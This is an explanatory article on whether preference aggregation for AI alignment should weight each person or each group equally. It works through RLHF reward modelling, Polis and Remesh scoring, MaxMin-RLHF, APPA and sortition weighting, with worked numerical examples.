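# One person one vote versus one group one vote in aggregating values for AI

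## What does it mean to give each person, or each group, one vote over an AI's values?

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems ask many people how those systems should behave, then combine the answers into one objective, ranking or set of rules. Combining the answers is called aggregation, a term from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. People disagree about what an AI should say on politics, religion, sex or health, so the result depends on how much weight each person's answer gets.

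Counting persons equally ("one person, one vote") gives everyone the same weight, so a group with 5 percent of the population has 5 percent of the influence over the AI's values. Counting groups equally ("one group, one vote") gives every group the same total weight whatever its size, so each member of a small group has more influence than each member of a large one. The groups might be ethnic, religious, linguistic or national. Legislatures have long used both methods. American states elect members of the House of Representatives roughly in proportion to their population, but each state elects two senators.

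### How preferences reach a model

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out step by step. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives any response a score. They pick its parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

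$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. Each comparison adds one term, which shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Developers then train the AI to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it near its earlier behaviour.

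When annotators really disagree, fitting a single score to their judgments aggregates their preferences, even if nobody intended it. If they shared one standard and differed only by random mistakes, it would be ordinary statistics. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, favours broad acceptability, so a response that nearly everyone finds tolerable can beat one that a narrow majority likes best.

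Companies also ask the public how their AI should behave. In the exercise behind Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot, or added their own, through Polis, an open-source platform for large online deliberations. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), which used the resulting rules as a yardstick, reports 1,127 proposed statements and 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of several prompts. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where these rankings departed from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and drafted amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted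 some of the amendments, deferred others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

Even where participants literally vote, their votes do not decide the outcome as ballots in an election do. OpenAI's staff could decline a change that the participants' rankings supported. In RLHF, an annotator's choice slightly changes the parameters of a reward model, which then scores responses to prompts the annotator never saw. Training can also turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in how often the AI gives each response. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained AI gives a response with probability proportional to the response's earlier probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher,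 it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 10$ and about 148 times as likely at $\beta = 50$. "One vote" here therefore means an equal share of influence on the aggregate, and one person's share can be a fraction or a multiple of another's.

### Where weight enters

Recruitment determines whose values are counted before any formula combines them. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's exercise lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's people, and everyone had to be able to read English. An average that counts each participant equally therefore gives people in the United States about eight times the weight that their share of the world's population would. Sana and colleagues point out that the pools of raters behind RLHF are also typically convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach, and that they over-represent some demographics.

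A study can also recruit people by one principle and weight their answers by the other. Anthropic (2026) questioned 51,993 people for its Public Record, which is an opinion survey about AI and not a source of training data. It drew 52 parallel samples, one for each state plus the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The target was about 1,000 people in most samples and about 500 in Puerto Rico and five states with small populations, such as Wyoming and Vermont. This recruitment comes close to one state, one vote, and it gives tolerably accurate estimates for small states. Anthropic then weighted the answers to match the population, which restored one person, one vote in the national figures. Training a model on the unweighted answers would have given a resident of Vermont far more influence than a resident of Texas.

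After recruitment comes the number of judgments each person supplies. The RLHF loss above has no term for the annotator. It adds up comparisons, so someone who makes 200 of them pulls ten times as hard as someone who makes 20, and the thing that gets an equal vote is the comparison. Sana and colleagues repair this by dividing each rater's total loss by the number of comparisons that rater made, which they describe as "one person, one voice". They then multiply by a weight for each rater:

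$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i} \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of comparisons from rater $i$, $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on one of them, and $w_i$ is the weight. How much the division by $N_i$ matters depends on the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computed its summary figures for 44 cases both ways, once with every pair counting equally and once with every annotator counting equally, and the two versions differed by less than one point in each category.

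A designer can use the weights $w_i$ to correct for lopsided recruitment. Sana and colleagues based theirs on sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. They used PRISM, a dataset with 57,750 usable comparisons from 1,394 raters with recorded demographics, and defined a lottery over panels of 145 raters that match the American adult population on seven attributes, including ethnicity, religion, age and education. A rater's weight is the probability of landing on such a panel. They trained one model on all the data with these weights, another on the comparisons of a single drawn panel, and a third on all the data without weights. GPT-5.2 then judged which model's answers better fitted the rules from Anthropic's public exercise. Against the unweighted model, the model with lottery weights won 52.0 percent of the time and the single-panel model won 61.8 percent of the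 time.

So the weights changed behaviour, though 52 percent is a slim margin. The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret. The weighted loss provably equals the single-panel loss averaged over the whole lottery, so the two schemes give people the same expected influence. The single panel must therefore have done better for some reason other than the intended weights, such as the luck of that one draw or the course of training on a smaller dataset. Only 56 of the 145 people on this "American" panel had a study location in the United States.

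The quotas in this method are set for groups, but their purpose is to count persons equally, so they represent each group roughly in proportion to its population. A scheme can use group labels to measure representation without giving groups equal votes.

How much each person counts also depends on when the designer combines people's views. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes three designs. Standard RLHF pools everyone's raw comparisons and fits one model. "Virtual democracy" learns a separate model of each person and has the models vote on each decision. The third design also learns separate models, but merges them directly into one. When comparisons are pooled, people who supply more of them have more influence unless someone corrects for it. Designers who learn a separate model for each person have to decide explicitly how much weight each one gets.

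Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals. The agents reliably shifted policies towards the preferences of the personas they represented, but agents instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. Prediction errors can also make influence unequal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that predicts how each participant would rank draft group statements and then combines the predicted rankings. If the predictions are worse for people from under-represented groups, or for people who struggle to put their views into words, those people have less influence on the outcome, although every ranking formally has equal weight.

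### The formulas and a worked example

Leave those leaks aside and suppose that a designer can set influence exactly. Let each person belong to one of $G$ groups, let group $g$ have $n_g$ members out of a total population of $N$, and let $\bar u_g$ be the average utility of its members, where utility is a number for how well an AI's behaviour serves a person. The aggregate is

$$W = \sum_g w_g \, \bar u_g$$

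with group weights $w_g$ that add up to 1. Counting persons equally sets $w_g = n_g/N$, and $W$ is then simply the average over all individuals. Counting groups equally sets $w_g = 1/G$. Each member of group $g$ then has a weight of $1/(G n_g)$, which is $N/(G n_g)$ times the weight of the average person.

Take 1,000 people in three groups and two policies for the AI, X and Y.

| Group | Members | Group weight, counting persons | Group weight, counting groups | Weight of one member, counting groups (average person = 1) | Utility under X | Utility under Y |
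|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 150 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 50 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 6.67 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If each person counts equally, X scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.715 and Y scores 0.615, so X wins. If each group counts equally, X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.63, so Y wins. Preferences are the same in both calculations, but the second gives a member of C 16 times the weight of a member of A. Since A's members each lose 0.2 by moving from X to Y while everyone else gains 0.3, X wins exactly when A's group weight is above 0.6.

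Counting persons equally is not the same as majority rule, which is another reason to be careful with the word "vote". An average takes account of how much people gain or lose, which a ballot ignores. Here both methods choose X, which 800 people prefer, over Y, which 200 prefer. But suppose Y's score for A's members were 0.76 instead of 0.6, almost as high as X's. X would still win a ballot by 800 to 200, but Y's average would rise to 0.743 and Y would win on averages, with every person still counted equally.

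That creates a practical difficulty, because RLHF data look more like ballots. Annotators mark which response is better, but usually not by how much. Halpern and colleagues show that, under the usual non-linear models of how annotators choose, two populations can produce identical comparison data but differ in average utility. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* raises an older philosophical worry, that it is questionable to assume the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly. The utilities in the table are stipulated, but a real system has to estimate them, and it may do so less accurately for some groups than for others.

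The same weighted sum appears across the alignment literature with other quantities in place of utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes a population's overall preferences as the sum of each group's preferences times its population share. It then proposes that the AI's choices reflect those shares rather than achieve the best average, so that a group's favourite answer appears roughly in proportion to the group's size. The choice between counting persons and counting groups still matters under this approach, even though no single policy has to win. In the example, full proportionality to persons would mean X 80 percent of the time and Y 20 percent, while full proportionality to groups would mean X a third of the time and Y two thirds.

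Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the sum for survey answers, provided that the groups do not overlap and together cover everybody. They also show that an accurate total can hide large errors about each group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50 percent exactly right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

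In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how demographic groups in 131 countries would answer survey questions. They then combined the same predictions in three ways, changing only the group weights: by population share, equally, and with extra weight for the groups with the smallest shares. They measured the distance between each result and people's actual answers, so lower scores are better. Equal weights did best overall, by a small margin. With Phi-3.5, one of four models tested, the distance was 0.267 for equal weights and 0.275 for population shares. In one of the eight comparisons, population shares did better by 0.0001.

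This result concerns accurate estimation with imperfect predictors, so it doesn't support one group, one vote or settle how much influence a small group ought to have. The study measured how well each set of weights recovered the distribution of answers across a whole national population. The paper suggests that equal weights helped because the models' errors were larger for groups with more weight, and weighting by population share carried those errors into the estimate. The population shares were also rough, because the study calculated them by multiplying separate statistics for age, gender, religion and so on as if these were independent.

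### Unit, weight and inequality aversion

Arguments about persons and groups often conflate three choices that a designer can make separately. The first is the unit, meaning whether to aggregate individuals' numbers or group averages. The second is the weight each number gets. The third is inequality aversion, meaning how much extra priority goes to whoever is worse off.

Even without dividing people into groups, rules that treat everyone equally can lead to different decisions because some give more weight to reducing inequality. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both responses have the same average utility, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together, ranks the even one higher (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). The rule at the extreme counts only the most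 dissenting participant. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* calls this rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

Greater inequality aversion also requires better data. Halpern and colleagues report that data with only one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of types in the population and optimise for any of these objectives.

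Now return to the three groups and look inside A. Suppose that its average of 0.6 under Y hides 600 people at 0.8 and 200 people at 0, and that everyone else, under both policies, is exactly at their group's average. A designer who cares only about the worst-off unit then has two different rules available:

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group | 0.3 (group C) | 0.6 (groups A and C) | Y |
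| Worst-off person | 0.3 (each member of C) | 0 (200 members of A) | X |

Both rules have the greatest possible inequality aversion, and neither depends on weights, since multiplying C's weight by 16 does not change who is worst off. The rules differ only in whether they count people or groups. Averaging within A hides the 200 people at zero, so the group rule cannot give them priority. Training methods that maximise the utility of the worst-served group also count groups, so saying that they protect "the worst-off" is incomplete without specifying whether that means people or groups.

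Weighting groups equally favours small groups, which is not the same as favouring the badly off. If C were a small and very well-served elite, each of its members would still get 16 times the weight of a member of A. In the worked example, the small groups happen to fare worst under X, so counting groups equally and caring about the worst-off group favour the same option. Whether they do in reality depends on the population and how it is divided into groups.

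### A dial between persons and groups

Nothing forces a choice between the two pure schemes. Research on language technology has had a formula for the positions in between since Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, asked how well tools such as machine translation and question answering served the world's 6,500 or so languages. Their utility for a language is a system's performance as a fraction of the best achievable. They then weight language $l$, with $n_l$ speakers, by

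$$w_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

and add up weight times utility over all languages. At $\tau = 1$ a language counts in proportion to its speakers, which is counting persons equally. At $\tau = 0$ every language counts the same. Values in between shrink the advantage of large languages without removing it. India's Hindi speakers outnumber its Bodo speakers by about 430 to 1, for instance. Hindi weighs 430 times as much as Bodo at $\tau = 1$, about 11 times as much at $\tau = 0.4$, and the same at $\tau = 0$.

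Which languages most need work depends on how much weight is given to speakers and how much to languages. When Blasi and colleagues emphasised speakers, the priorities were Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and other widely spoken languages that were already fairly well served, because a small improvement in these reaches an enormous number of people. Balancing speakers and languages brought forward languages such as Amharic, Bambara, Bengali, Thai and Yoruba, which are both widely spoken and under-served. When languages were given still more weight, the list filled with those of small communities, including Aimele, Itelmen, North Sami and Warlpiri.

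In the example with groups A, B and C, setting $\tau = 0.4$ gives the groups weights of 0.54, 0.28 and 0.18. Each member of C then has about 5 times the weight of a member of A, compared with 16 times when groups count equally. Y wins by 0.63 to 0.60, but X wins when $\tau$ is above about 0.51.

The formula doesn't determine $\tau$, so someone has to choose it. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for language systems, used $\tau = 0.4$ to rank the most under-served languages, explaining only that this better balanced speakers against languages. The choice can greatly change the results. On named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, the same systems scored 0.4489 when languages were weighted by speakers and 0.0067 when all languages were weighted equally. The systems covered 60 languages, which included the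 first languages of 59 percent of the world's people.

In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) reported average performance across 22 officially recognised Indian languages and English, weighted by number of speakers, alongside a Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is the standard measure of income inequality. Here it is 0 when performance is equal across languages and approaches 1 when a single language has all of it. They weighted the average by speakers because they wanted to measure benefit to people, but their Gini coefficient counts each language once, whatever its size. When they worked out how best to spend a budget for labelling data, they gave improvements in the two measures equal weight, a coherent combination that is neither one person, one vote nor one language, one vote.

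This kind of arithmetic is also easier to apply to languages, because the formula assumes that a system serves every speaker of a language equally well. Blasi and colleagues knew that this was a simplification. In their data on question answering, speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania got about 10 percent less utility than speakers in Kenya. A language's average can therefore hide differences between its speakers, just as A's average hides differences between its members.

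The scores in these studies describe systems from 2021 to 2023 and are now out of date. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current picture. It counts the models available for 6,003 languages from 2020 to 2025 on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. The models are extremely concentrated in certain languages (a Gini coefficient of 0.91), and the gap is widening. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. The count shows where developers put effort but does not measure how well any given model works.

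They also found that, among languages with at least one model, the number of models rises roughly as the number of speakers to the power 0.31. As a value of $\tau$, 0.31 would be nearer to counting languages than to counting speakers, but nobody chose it, and the fit is loose. Differences in speaker numbers account for only about 30 percent of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, and the calculation leaves out the 2,171 languages that have no model. Much of the remaining variation seems to follow institutions and history. European languages tend to have more models than their speaker numbers predict, including several that no longer have native speakers, such as Latin and Old English. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million.

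## Which way of counting do existing systems and training methods use?

Ordinary RLHF counts neither persons nor groups. It counts judgments, so a group's influence depends on how much of the training data its members supply. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show this by dividing the annotators into groups. Let $p_u$ be the share of group $u$ who prefer one response to another, and let $\eta_u$ be the share of the feedback that comes from that group. A reward model fitted to the pooled data then learns the preference

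$$p = \sum_u \eta_u \, p_u$$

This is the weighted sum again, with each group weighted by its share of the data, $\eta_u$. If the annotators are a random sample of the population and each makes the same number of comparisons, $\eta_u$ is the group's population share and RLHF counts people equally. If a developer collects the same amount of data from every group, RLHF counts groups equally. Since annotators are usually a convenience sample, the weights tend to depend on who happened to be recruited.

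*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same process to a lottery. For each query, the lottery draws an annotator at random, with each annotator's chance equal to their share of the labelling on that query, and gives the answer that annotator would choose. The paper proves that a model trained by ordinary RLHF has, on average, the same effect on everyone's welfare as this lottery, assuming that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that users' queries resemble the training queries. An annotator who did a fifth of the labelling on medical questions therefore has a fifth of the influence over medical answers, but has none over political answers if they labelled no political questions.

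Influence stays proportional only if the developer does not push the model too hard towards high scores. The strength of this push is again $\beta$. Suppose the judgments split 80 to 20 between two responses that start out equally likely. At $\beta = 1$ the AI's answers match the split, but at $\beta = 10$ it gives the less popular response about once in a million answers.

A pooled reward model also fits small groups badly. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled model and the one that would suit a given group. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon_u (1 - \eta_u)$, where $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $\eta_u$ is its share of the data. If two equally distinctive groups supply 80 and 20 percent of the data, the smaller group's bound is four times the larger group's. The paper calls this an impossibility result,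 but it shows only that a single model can't suit every group perfectly, which follows from the groups' disagreement and would hold under any group weights.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different instructions about what to prefer, and trained reward models on various mixtures of the two. The first three columns of figures below show how often each reward model correctly predicted the annotators' choices. The last column, calculated here from their results, weights the two groups by their numbers in the training data.

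| Majority to minority in training data | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average, counting groups equally | Average, counting persons equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so from 2:1 onwards the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than chance. Whether it is a worse reward model overall depends on whether we count persons or groups. The "total" accuracy that Chakraborty and colleagues report in the fourth column counts by group, and it falls steadily as the minority shrinks. If each person counts equally, the model trained at 10:1 is as accurate for its population as the model trained at 1:1 is for its own. Their evaluation was therefore already based on one answer to the question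 that the method was meant to address.

### Polis and Remesh

Tools for public consultation include groups in the formula by design. In Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fills in missing votes with the statement's average. It then reduces the table to two dimensions that capture as much of the variation in votes as possible. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the participants into opinion groups whose members voted alike. Polis then scores each statement by multiplying together its approval rates in the different groups.

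The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation of the score from the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the details. If $A_g$ members of group $g$ agreed with a statement and $V_g$ voted on it, the score is

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 are pseudocounts. They set a group's rate to one half when none of its members has voted, and they keep the rate from being exactly 0 or 1 when only a few have.

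Suppose 900 participants fall into one group and 100 into another. A statement approved by 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small group has 86.5 percent support overall but scores only about 0.10. A statement approved by 60 percent of each group scores 0.36 and ranks much higher. The Computational Democracy Project says the score is meant to let one small group united in opposition keep a statement from ranking highly, which guards against a tyranny of the majority. The formula is Nash welfare with groups in place of persons, so it combines equal group votes with some inequality aversion.

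Group size has one minor effect, through the pseudocounts. When 300 people unanimously reject a statement, they multiply its score by 1/302, or about 0.003. When a group of three does the same, it multiplies the score by 1/5. A very small group has a much weaker veto, but beyond a few dozen voters, group size hardly matters because a unanimous rejection already lowers the score enough to defeat the statement.

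On Remesh, another deliberation platform, the organisers usually choose the groups, which in a peacebuilding exercise might be Israelis and Palestinians. A statement's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, and the United Nations used Remesh in its peacebuilding efforts in Libya.

Neither score includes the groups' sizes, but the two can rank different statements highest for bridging a divide. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues give an example in *The Structure of Bridging* with 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, where 60 people approve a statement.

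| How the 60 approvers are spread | Approval rates | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of the 70 and 30 of the 30 | 3/7 and 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The product is highest when the same number of people in each group approve, and the minimum is highest when the same proportion do. Polis would therefore rank the second statement higher, even though 40 of the 70 people in the larger group reject it.

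The product of the groups' approval rates favours the small group for the same reason that equal group weights do. When both rates are 0.6, one more approver in the group of 30 raises the product by 0.02, and one more in the group of 70 raises it by less than 0.009, a ratio of 70 to 30. When the groups' rates differ, one more approver in the group with the higher rate does not change the minimum at all.

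The two platforms also get their groups differently. Remesh's organisers must decide in advance which division matters. Polis derives its groups from the votes using k-means clustering, so nobody has to name a minority beforehand. However, k-means will divide participants into clusters even if their opinions form a continuum. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can depend heavily on the clustering, and Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division of the participants.

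### How Anthropic used the Polis score

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used this score when they gave about 1,000 Americans a say over a chatbot's rules. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers ranked statements by the product of the opinion groups' approval rates and worked down the list until they had 95 different ideas, which in effect set a threshold of 0.723. The paper's analysis covers 275 statements, far fewer than the 1,127 that Sana and colleagues count as contributed, probably because the organisers first removed duplicates and irrelevant entries. The final constitution had 75 clauses.

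The threshold of 0.723 requires at least 72 percent approval in every opinion group, because the score is a product of approval rates and no rate can exceed 1. Two groups with equal rates would each need about 85 percent. If everyone in a group with 80 percent of the participants approves a statement, and 70 percent of the other group does too, the statement has 94 percent support overall but scores 0.70 and is excluded. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included.

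A majority could not get a statement adopted if another opinion group opposed it, so the selection rule was not the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes, in which principles chosen by most participants govern. That description does fit the position of people who were too few or too scattered to form a cluster, because they had only their individual votes inside someone else's group.

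The choice of rule may have made little difference here. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. This means that on half of the statements, roughly 70 percent or more of every opinion group agreed, so a plain count of approvals would probably have ranked many of the same statements near the top. The rule could have disadvantaged the majority only on statements that were popular in one group and not in another.

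*Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model trained on the public's constitution performed at least as well as the model trained on Anthropic's own. This is encouraging for public input in general, but it cannot show whether group votes were the right way to count. To test that, Anthropic would have had to train another model on the statements with the highest overall approval.

### Equal approval from opposing sides

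*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule for individual answers. When a user asks about a controversial topic, the AI should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided the same percentage of each side approves. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the rule mathematically. They start from the Pareto frontier, the answers for which no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. From these they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, $|s_1 - s_2|$. If the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side, it contains exactly one point where the scores are equal. That point also maximises the lower of the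 two scores, so in theory the rule picks the same answer as Remesh's minimum.

Each side counts equally, whatever its size. On an issue that splits the public 90 to 10, an answer with 65 percent approval on both sides would beat one with 90 percent approval on the larger side and 50 percent on the smaller. The second answer would lose even though 86 percent of the public approves of it. Stray and colleagues mention in a footnote that a designer might prefer approval in proportion to the number of people on each side, and that their framework allows this.

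They tested the rule on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they took ten real Reddit posts as prompts and collected eight responses to each. Five came from different AI models answering in their usual way. The other three came from GPT 5.4, which wrote one response arguing for each side and a balanced response with a short paragraph from each side's perspective. The 7,434 American participants first stated their position on an issue, which determined their side, and then rated responses without knowing where they came from.

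The balanced response reached maximum equal approval most often. The two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5 percent on average. Both sides approved more of a response that argued only for their own side, but by less than 10 percent. The default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not.

The study deliberately used issues on which American opinion is most divided. When two sides are close in size, counting persons and counting sides give them nearly the same weight, so the results are less informative about lopsided issues, where the choice between the two methods has the most effect. The sides were also much looser groups than religions or ethnicities, because people chose a side on each issue and could be in the majority on gun control and the minority on abortion.

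### Training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose in place of ordinary RLHF, does not weight groups by size at all. It trains the AI to maximise the utility of the worst-served group:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; F_u(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's behaviour and $F_u$ is its average score under group $u$'s own reward model. The full objective also includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

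The method first sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups without using demographic labels. It assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best explains their choices, refits each reward model to its group's new members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Then, in every round of training, it finds the group the AI currently serves worst and adjusts the AI to serve that group better.

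Chakraborty and colleagues justify this by an egalitarian principle about the minimum utility of all *individuals*, but their formula takes the minimum over groups, so it can miss badly served people, as the worst-off-group rule did in the worked example. The formula also requires the groups' scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons alone do not provide. The RLHF loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model does not affect its fit to the data but can change which group counts as worst served.

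The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority, which made up 80 percent of the data, preferred whichever review a sentiment classifier rated more positive, while the minority always preferred the shorter one. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This conflict was very easy to resolve because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both.

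A second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, according to each group's preferences. With ordinary RLHF on data mixed at 10:1, the minority's win rate was 45 or 46 percent in all three pairs. With MaxMin-RLHF it was between 56 and 60 percent. The majority's win rate also rose, by between half a point and 2.4 points. Compared with ordinary RLHF at any mixture, the majority's win rate fell by at most about one point. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of that size mean little.

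The gain for the minority is probably overstated. MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from an even mixture of the two groups. If so, the fair comparison is with ordinary RLHF at 1:1, and the second group's gain is between 2 and 8 points. The clustering step was also unusually easy, because it looked for two groups in data that the researchers had built from exactly two. After four rounds it had placed every simulated user correctly. Real annotators may not fall into two groups, or into any definite number of groups.

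In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues introduced a related method called Group Robust Preference Optimization. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes the method as optimizing for the worst-served group and updating each group's weight according to how badly the model fits that group.

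The same work included a simpler variant, IS-DPO, which corrects only for unequal group sizes. If one group supplies 900 comparisons and another supplies 100, a full correction makes each comparison from the second group count nine times as much, which amounts to one group, one vote. When groups are the same size, IS-DPO changes nothing, while the robust method still puts more weight on whichever group the model fits worse. Srewa and colleagues object that worst-group methods discard what the model could learn from the other groups.

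### Equal votes for groups, and extra weight for those left behind

APPA trains an AI using scores from groups, each of which is a country or a demographic category that keeps its data private. In every round of training, the AI predicts how a typical group would answer survey questions, and each group returns a score for how closely the prediction matches its own members' views. To combine the scores, APPA compromises between taking a plain average over groups, which is one group, one vote, and taking the lowest score.

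APPA instead keeps a running record, $h_g$, of how well the AI has served each group on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the group a weight of

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

A group whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the other's weight, and every group keeps some influence. The method puts these weights into a formula that behaves much like a weighted sum. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method goes back to the plain average.

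Srewa and colleagues compared the three rules on small language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, using international surveys from the Pew Research Center and American surveys broken down by demographic group. In one task the AI predicted how a group's answers would be distributed, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. These are some of the results, with the average over groups first and the worst-served group second:

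| Task and model | Plain average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, distribution (Gemma-2-2B) | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, ranking (Gemma-2-2B) | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| American groups, distribution (Llama-3.2-3B) | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| American groups, ranking (Gemma-2-2B) | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |

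The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 28 percent for the worst-served group, comes from the second row. In the fourth row, that group gains only 0.006 over the plain average, while the average over groups falls by 0.015. In the first and third rows, training on the minimum left the worst-served group slightly worse off than training on the average did. A worst-group objective evidently doesn't guarantee the best result for the worst-served group, perhaps because training that follows one group at a time learns less overall.

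Some groups did worse under APPA than under plain averaging, and others did better. The scores average over groups, so India and Australia count the same, although India has about fifty times as many inhabitants. Without population weights, it is impossible to tell whether most people did better or worse under APPA.

Srewa and colleagues also say that plain averaging favours "majority groups". Plain averaging gives every group the same weight, so this must mean a majority of groups rather than of people. If six countries out of eight hold similar views, they outvote the other two, even if those two have more people. Equal group votes can thus create a new kind of minority, made up of groups with unusual opinions.

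The researchers took the groups in these experiments from the surveys' categories. The American groups include men, Protestants, Republicans and people in the South, so one person can belong to all four. The groups' preferences were also partly artificial. Another model, trained on the survey data, predicted how each group would answer every question, and the researchers treated its predictions as the truth in both training and evaluation.

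### Matching the sample to the population

Sana and colleagues kept the formula nearly the same but changed who supplies the data. They use a lottery to pick panels of raters that resemble the American population. Many lotteries could do this, so they chose the one that makes the smallest chance any rater has of being selected as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Two raters with the same recorded attributes have the same chance.

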